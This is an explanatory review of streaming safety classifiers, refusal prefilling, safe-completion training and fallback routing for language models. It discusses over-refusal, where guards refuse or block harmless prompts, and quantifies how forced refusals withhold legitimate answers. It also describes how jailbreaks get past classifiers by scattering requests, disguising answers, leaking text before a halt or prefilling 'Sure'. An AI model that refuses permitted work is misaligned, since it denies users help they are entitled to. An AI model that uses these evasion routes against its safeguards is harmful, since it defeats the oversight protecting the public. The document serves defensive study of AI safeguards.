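Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the text looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then made the system cheaper in two steps, and ended with the following design:

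1. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every token and scores the exchange, at almost no extra cost.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.
3. The system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful answer often starts with harmless words. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm scores are highest. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, and the live system uses a similar running average, so that a single stray high score doesn't end an answer.

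The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
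| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The refusal rate fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores live traffic without acting on the scores.

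The evidence for greater robustness is thin too, because testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate, they would have expected 3.7. But if attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time even if the final system were no more robust than the first. At the two-stage system's rate, a result this low would occur nearly half the time. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

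### When the user has already seen the text

A halt stops new text, but it can't take back what is already on the user's screen. This is a form of leakage that a classifier's accuracy does not measure. The number of harmful tokens that a user sees before a halt is roughly

$$\ell = \max(0,\; d + s - b)$$

Here $d$ is the number of harmful tokens the classifier needs to detect the harm, $s$ is the number the model writes while the classifier is deciding, and $b$ is the number held in a buffer before display. If $d = 12$ and $s = 3$, the user sees 15 harmful tokens without a buffer and none with a 20-token buffer.

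Sharma and colleagues discovered this problem by accident. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer. Because of an error elsewhere, the system had kept sending text after the flag, up to 128 tokens. That is about 100 words, enough for a short set of instructions.

Research results often omit this leakage. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on recorded jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged any point in the answer, and acknowledged that this may understate attack success. SafeProbing likewise counts every flagged answer as a full refusal, which is accurate only if the user has seen none of the text.

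Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested how promptly guards halted 813 unsafe answers. A halt counted as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm first appeared, so the user could have read almost all of that sentence. The team's guard, StreamGuard, halted 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The larger strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a public guard from Alibaba, halted 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%.

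Computing time was a minor part of the delay. The guards took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than even an 8-billion-parameter model needed to write its next token. Recognising the harm usually takes longer, because a guard must classify a sentence before it is complete. The tests also halted an answer only after two unsafe scores in a row, which reduces false alarms but lets at least one more token through.

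StreamGuard tries to act sooner by predicting how harmful the answer will become. To create its training data, the team had several models write 16 continuations of each partial answer in total, then averaged the harm scores of the results. A partial answer can therefore get a high score before it contains anything harmful.

Other researchers regard early halts as a fault. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor from *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) tended to intervene before that token, which *NExT-Guard* attributes to alarming keywords. An early halt reduces leakage when an answer does become harmful, but it is a problem when the guard also halts a harmless answer that uses similar words.

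Buffering avoids this choice by letting the guard check more text before the user sees it. At 50 tokens per second, holding back a 20-token sentence delays the first words by 0.4 seconds, plus the time for the check. Holding back a 500-token answer delays them by ten seconds, plus the check.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until it passes a guard's check. The guard checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so checking should add little delay after the first sentence.

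Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% depending on the test set. A sentence buffer also cannot take back a sentence that the guard has wrongly let through. On BeaverTails, SentGuard caught 76% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 84% by the second, so for some answers the user would already have read the first sentence before the answer was stopped.

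An exact guarantee is possible for simpler rules. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a text filter whose streamed output matches what a fully buffered check would release. This works only for a narrow policy that the operator has specified in advance. The filter does not account for context and would miss the same information if it were reworded.

The next table compares the methods. For those that check the text, temperature affects what the model writes but cannot undo a halt.

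| Method | What triggers it | What it changes | Does the effect depend on temperature? | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Nothing; it runs on every prompt | Probabilities of the first two tokens | Yes | Text after the second token; jailbreaks that also fool the expert |
| Value-filtered decoding | A candidate token with a low estimated value | The tokens the decoder may choose | Partly; more candidates may fail at high temperatures | Wrong estimates; steps at which every candidate fails |
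| SafeProbing | A warning phrase that fits the text at a checkpoint | Replaces the answer with a fixed refusal | Not after a hit | Harm the model does not recognise; text shown before the hit |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A high combined score during the exchange | Stops the answer | Not after a halt | Well-disguised text; topics outside the constitution; text shown before the halt |
| SentGuard | A sentence that the guard judges unsafe | Withholds the sentence and can stop the answer | Not after a halt | Sentences the guard wrongly passes |

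The two approaches could also be combined. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding a streaming classifier's scores directly into sampling, which could steer an answer away from harm before the classifier has to stop it.

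## What do forced refusals cost, and what else could a flag trigger?

If a detect-only system wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the user still gets the full answer, whereas a hard block withholds it. A prefilled refusal often withholds it too, because a model that has to continue from "I'm sorry" tends to invent a reason for refusing, as Vicuna did in the Prefix Guidance test.

Harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so even an accurate detector can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The detector flags 90 harmful prompts and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. If every flag forces a refusal, 198 of the 288 refusals, or 69%, are responses to harmless prompts.

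For a harmful share $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi r}$$

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the mix of prompts.

| Harmful share of 10,000 prompts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
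| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 96% |

Many safety test sets resemble the first row, so the precision reported on them is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. The 2% rate in the example is close to the 2.7% inferred for Gradient-Controlled Decoding on ToxicChat. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic measured for its latest streaming classifiers, the 9,900 harmless prompts would produce only about five false flags.

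Forcing a refusal on the 90 correctly flagged prompts also prevents fewer than 90 harmful answers, because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. If it would have given a harmful answer to 8% of them, forcing refusals prevents about seven harmful answers and withholds up to 198 harmless ones, or roughly 27 for each harmful answer prevented. If most of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks and 40% would have succeeded, the ratio falls to between five and six. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do, and on whether the flag could trigger something less drastic than a refusal.

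### Adding a warning to the prompt

A less restrictive response to a flag is to add a warning to the prompt and let the model generate its own answer. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang and colleagues trained a separate model, GuardAdvisor, to label each prompt and generate a one- or two-sentence explanation of the label. If the prompt raises no concern, the main model receives it unchanged. Otherwise, the system puts the explanation before the prompt, and the main model answers the combined text. GuardAdvisor also generates comments for some harmless prompts, such as notes about typing errors or requests for live data that the main model can't access.

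GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.1% of harmless test prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones, an average of 90.5%. WildGuard had nearly the same average but caught slightly more of the harmful prompts (89.1%). Llama Guard 4 caught 94.2% of the harmful prompts but correctly classified only 64.4% of the harmless ones.

An earlier version of GuardAdvisor, trained only on example answers, caught 97.8% of harmful prompts but cleared just 69.0% of harmless ones. Further training lowered the first figure by about 12 points and raised the second by 26. That trade is sensible if a flag blocks the prompt but debatable if it only adds a warning, because a needless warning may do little harm, while a harmful prompt that GuardAdvisor misses gets no warning.

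The evidence that advice improves answers comes only from harmless prompts. A judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with GuardAdvisor's comments to those without them 63.1% of the time on prompts with noisy text, and 68.8% on prompts that tested honesty about the model's limits. But when GPT-4o wrote the comments for the noisy prompts, the judge preferred the unadvised answer 59.1% of the time. The main experiments don't measure whether advice prevents harmful answers, and the only evidence on over-refusal is two worked examples.

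Huang and colleagues report that the system adds between 2.3% and 10.1% to response time, depending on the model and on whether 0.1% or 10% of prompts are harmful. These figures seem to leave out false flags, because they match a calculation in which only the harmful prompts need a second answer. If GuardAdvisor also flagged 4.9% of harmless prompts, the overhead on Llama-3.1-8B when 0.1% of prompts are harmful would rise from 2.7% to about 7.6%. Running GuardAdvisor alongside the first answer, and interrupting that answer if necessary, would recover some of the time.

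After a correct flag, the main risk is that the model ignores the advice. Added text worked very well as a defence for Ding and colleagues, but their text explicitly ordered the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas an explanation of a risk leaves the model room to comply with them. The proof in the paper's appendix covers only forced refusals, so it doesn't address this risk.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

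Some requests have no correct label, because a safe answer and a dangerous answer to the same question differ only in how detailed they are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle such requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to choose between complying and refusing, fully answered one wording of the request and refused another that asked for the same information.

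Safe-completion training teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one score $s$ rates how well the answer follows the safety policy and another, $h$, rates how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ would earn a reward of zero. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.1, and a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.6. The overview earns the most, so the model learns to give as much help as the policy allows. A clear explanation of why it can't help also counts towards $h$.

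OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to suit this training. The old policy required the model to refuse requests for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the model should consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who states a plan to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

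Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers per prompt. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. The team also reports that its answers were more helpful and its failures less severe. However, the team measured helpfulness only on answers graded safe, so the two models' helpfulness scores may cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

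GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question opens with "Sorry" and declines to give specifics. It then refers the user to professional standards and offers a circuit template without numbers. A phrase-matching program would count this as an ordinary refusal, although most of the text is permitted help. Text after an apology can therefore be useful as well as dangerous. This is a reason to let a model continue after a prefilled refusal if its training has taught it what to add.

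Safe-completion training happens before decoding, and random sampling can still produce an unsafe answer from a model trained this way. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for similar replies at inference time. It keeps the refusal and steers the reply towards an explanation and safe alternatives.

### Checking the first response before acting

A flag can also prompt a second look at what the model has already written. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, compare a prompt's harm score with the model's first response and intervene only if the two conflict. Fixed rules score the most obvious prompts, and a probe on the model's activations scores most of the others. The system then acts as follows:

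| Prompt score | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Generate again with a guidance prompt | Keep the answer |
| Between the thresholds, or unlike the training data | Keep the refusal | Keep the answer |
| High | Keep the refusal | Replace the answer with a fixed refusal |

RISA is close to a hard block for high-scoring prompts, because both outcomes are refusals. However, a program decides whether the first response was a refusal by looking for fixed text. If the model apologised and then gave the harmful information, the program could count the response as a refusal and release it.

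Chang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The table gives the results without and with RISA. "Harmful" is the share of answers to harmful prompts that judges marked as unsafe compliance, and the last column shows over-refusal.

| Model | Do-Not-Answer: refused | Do-Not-Answer: harmful | HarmBench: refused | HarmBench: harmful | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
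|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 68% → 90% | 20% → 7% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% → 94% | 3% → 0% | 67% → 98% | 29% → 2% | 4% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% → 92% | 0% → 0% | 77% → 95% | 6% → 1% | 7% → 13% |

The biggest increases in refusals prevented almost no harm. On Do-Not-Answer, RISA made Llama refuse 44 percentage points more of the prompts, but only 3% of Llama's original answers were harmful. Most of the answers RISA replaced there were probably cautious replies that a user would have found more useful than a fixed refusal. On HarmBench, by contrast, the extra refusals cut Llama's rate of harmful answers by 27 percentage points.

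RISA was less reliable at undoing mistaken refusals than at correcting harmful answers. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen3-4B's over-refusal fell from 55% to 46%, but Llama's rose from 4% to 8%. Chang and colleagues explain that undoing a refusal takes an extra step. After a mistake, RISA chooses the right action with probability $q$. Replacing a harmful answer with fixed text always works, so RISA corrects a share $q$ of those errors. To correct a mistaken refusal, RISA also needs the model to agree to answer on its second try, which happens with probability $\rho$, so it corrects only a share $\rho q$ of mistaken refusals.

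In practice, $q$ was also low for mistaken refusals. RISA triggered regeneration for 42% to 79% of them on OR-Bench and at most 30% on XSTest. An operator can therefore guarantee a refusal by forcing it, but depends on the model to reverse one.

RISA's replacement policy also requires waiting for the complete first response before releasing any of it, so a streaming service could no longer show text immediately.

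### Sending the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used flags to switch models rather than force a refusal. If classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities to train a competitor, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and argued that an answer from a capable older model is much better than a refusal.

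Switching to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what the strongest model can do. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer, and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give. Some risk remains because only the weaker model's own safeguards limit what it writes. In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but the company blocked flagged responses in those tests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8. The results therefore don't show how much a user could achieve with the weaker model's help.

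Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. For example, if every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request.

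Fortune (2026) reported that some users had complained about over-blocking by Anthropic's earlier filters, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among the concerns about Fable 5. The underlying model was probably not the main cause, since it had very low over-refusal rates in the tests reported in Anthropic's system card. By September, Anthropic had adjusted the safety interventions for Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

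Developers who use the API have to switch the fallback on. They can name their own fallback models or let Anthropic choose one for each category of refusal, though some categories have no recommended fallback, so the request is still refused. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow fallback normally go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so a single false flag can lower the quality of several answers.

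When a classifier stops a streaming answer partway through, the weaker fallback model continues from the text already written, so the stopped answer acts as a prefill for its replacement. In a non-streaming request, Anthropic's system removes the partial text and the weaker model starts over. Starting over seems safer, because harmful opening text can make harmful continuations more likely.

### How software learns that an answer was refused

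A refusal by Anthropic's classifiers arrives as a successful response, not an error. Its stop-reason field contains "refusal", and another field may name the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Monitoring that counts only errors will miss these refusals, so Anthropic tells developers to log them separately.

Anthropic's guide to refusal types explains that a refusal the model writes itself is ordinary text. Its stop reason would normally be "end_turn", which Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists for an answer that finished naturally. A prefilled refusal would look the same unless the operator added a separate signal. A customer's software could easily offer another model after a classifier refusal, but it would have to interpret the text to recognise a prefilled one.

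When an answer is halted, the developer may also need to supply a message. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, an earlier version of its guidance, says that the API adds no explanation when it stops an answer. It also says that developers should remove or reword the offending turn before continuing, or the refusals will go on. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has separate codes for a streaming classifier's refusal, for filtered content and for a guardrail that stopped generation.

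Anthropic's billing rules suggest that false flags are more common in cybersecurity and in its general category than in three other categories, including biology, although it doesn't publish the rates. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for refusals before any output in those three categories, because it measures low volumes of false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or the general category.

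### Who can force the opening words?

Whoever runs the model can force the opening of an answer, because they control the text it continues from. A customer of a hosted API can do so only if the provider allows it. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic announced in its release notes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilling. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to use system prompt instructions instead. Code that prefills answers can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

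The release notes don't include a reason for the change. One plausible reason is safety, since attackers can use the feature to start a reply with "Sure" as easily as developers can use it to add "Sorry", and Kwon's experiments show how much damage an agreeing opening can do. Another is that these models can reason before they answer, which complicates where the prefilled text should go.

A system prompt telling the model to begin with "Sorry" is not an exact substitute for a prefill, because it makes that opening likely rather than certain. Printing "Sorry" above the model's reply in an app would not help either, because the model would have written the reply without that word in its context.

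API customers can still use most of the other responses to a flag:

| What a flag triggers | Cost of a false flag | Risk after a correct flag | Can an API customer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (detect-only) | None | The model answers as usual | Yes |
| Hard block | The whole answer | None from the model | Yes |
| Prefilled refusal | Usually the whole answer | The model refuses, then complies | Only if the API allows prefilling |
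| Advice in the prompt | A more cautious answer, or a needless refusal | The model ignores the advice | Yes |
| A weaker model | Some quality | The weaker model gives harmful help | Yes |
| RISA | The answer, if the score is high | The program mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal | Partly; the probe needs the model's activations |

For customers who cannot prefill, the nearest alternative is a hard block in their own software. It gives a stronger guarantee than prefilling and avoids paying for the model's answer.

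### When is a block worth its cost?

A hard block is easiest to justify when one harmful answer could do enormous damage. Losing 27 useful answers for each harmful one prevented would still clearly be worthwhile if the harmful answer might help someone make a biological weapon. Soft responses are hard to justify in such cases, because a determined attacker can keep trying until a soft response fails to prevent a harmful answer.

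Anthropic gave a related argument for broad coverage. It had been blocking only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, its strongest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A narrow filter will miss some harmful requests when they look so similar to helpful ones, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model and accepted many more false flags.

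When a request is ambiguous and could do only limited harm, a softer response is better than a refusal. A question about how burglars choose houses could come from a novelist, a worried homeowner or a burglar. A general answer without operational detail would help the first two and tell the burglar little that is new, whereas a refusal would deny the novelist and the homeowner a useful answer to prevent a minor harm. This approach works only if the dangerous part can be left out, which is impossible when the user asks for a single piece of information that is itself dangerous.

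Operators can also reduce the harm a strict block does to legitimate users by checking who is asking. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations, though it has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2. At the June launch, Anthropic's approved cyberdefence partners could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The same block would do more damage among such users than among the public. If one in 10,000 of their prompts were harmful, the example detector would make about 200 false flags for every correct one. But a verified account can still be stolen or misused. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from these models, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.
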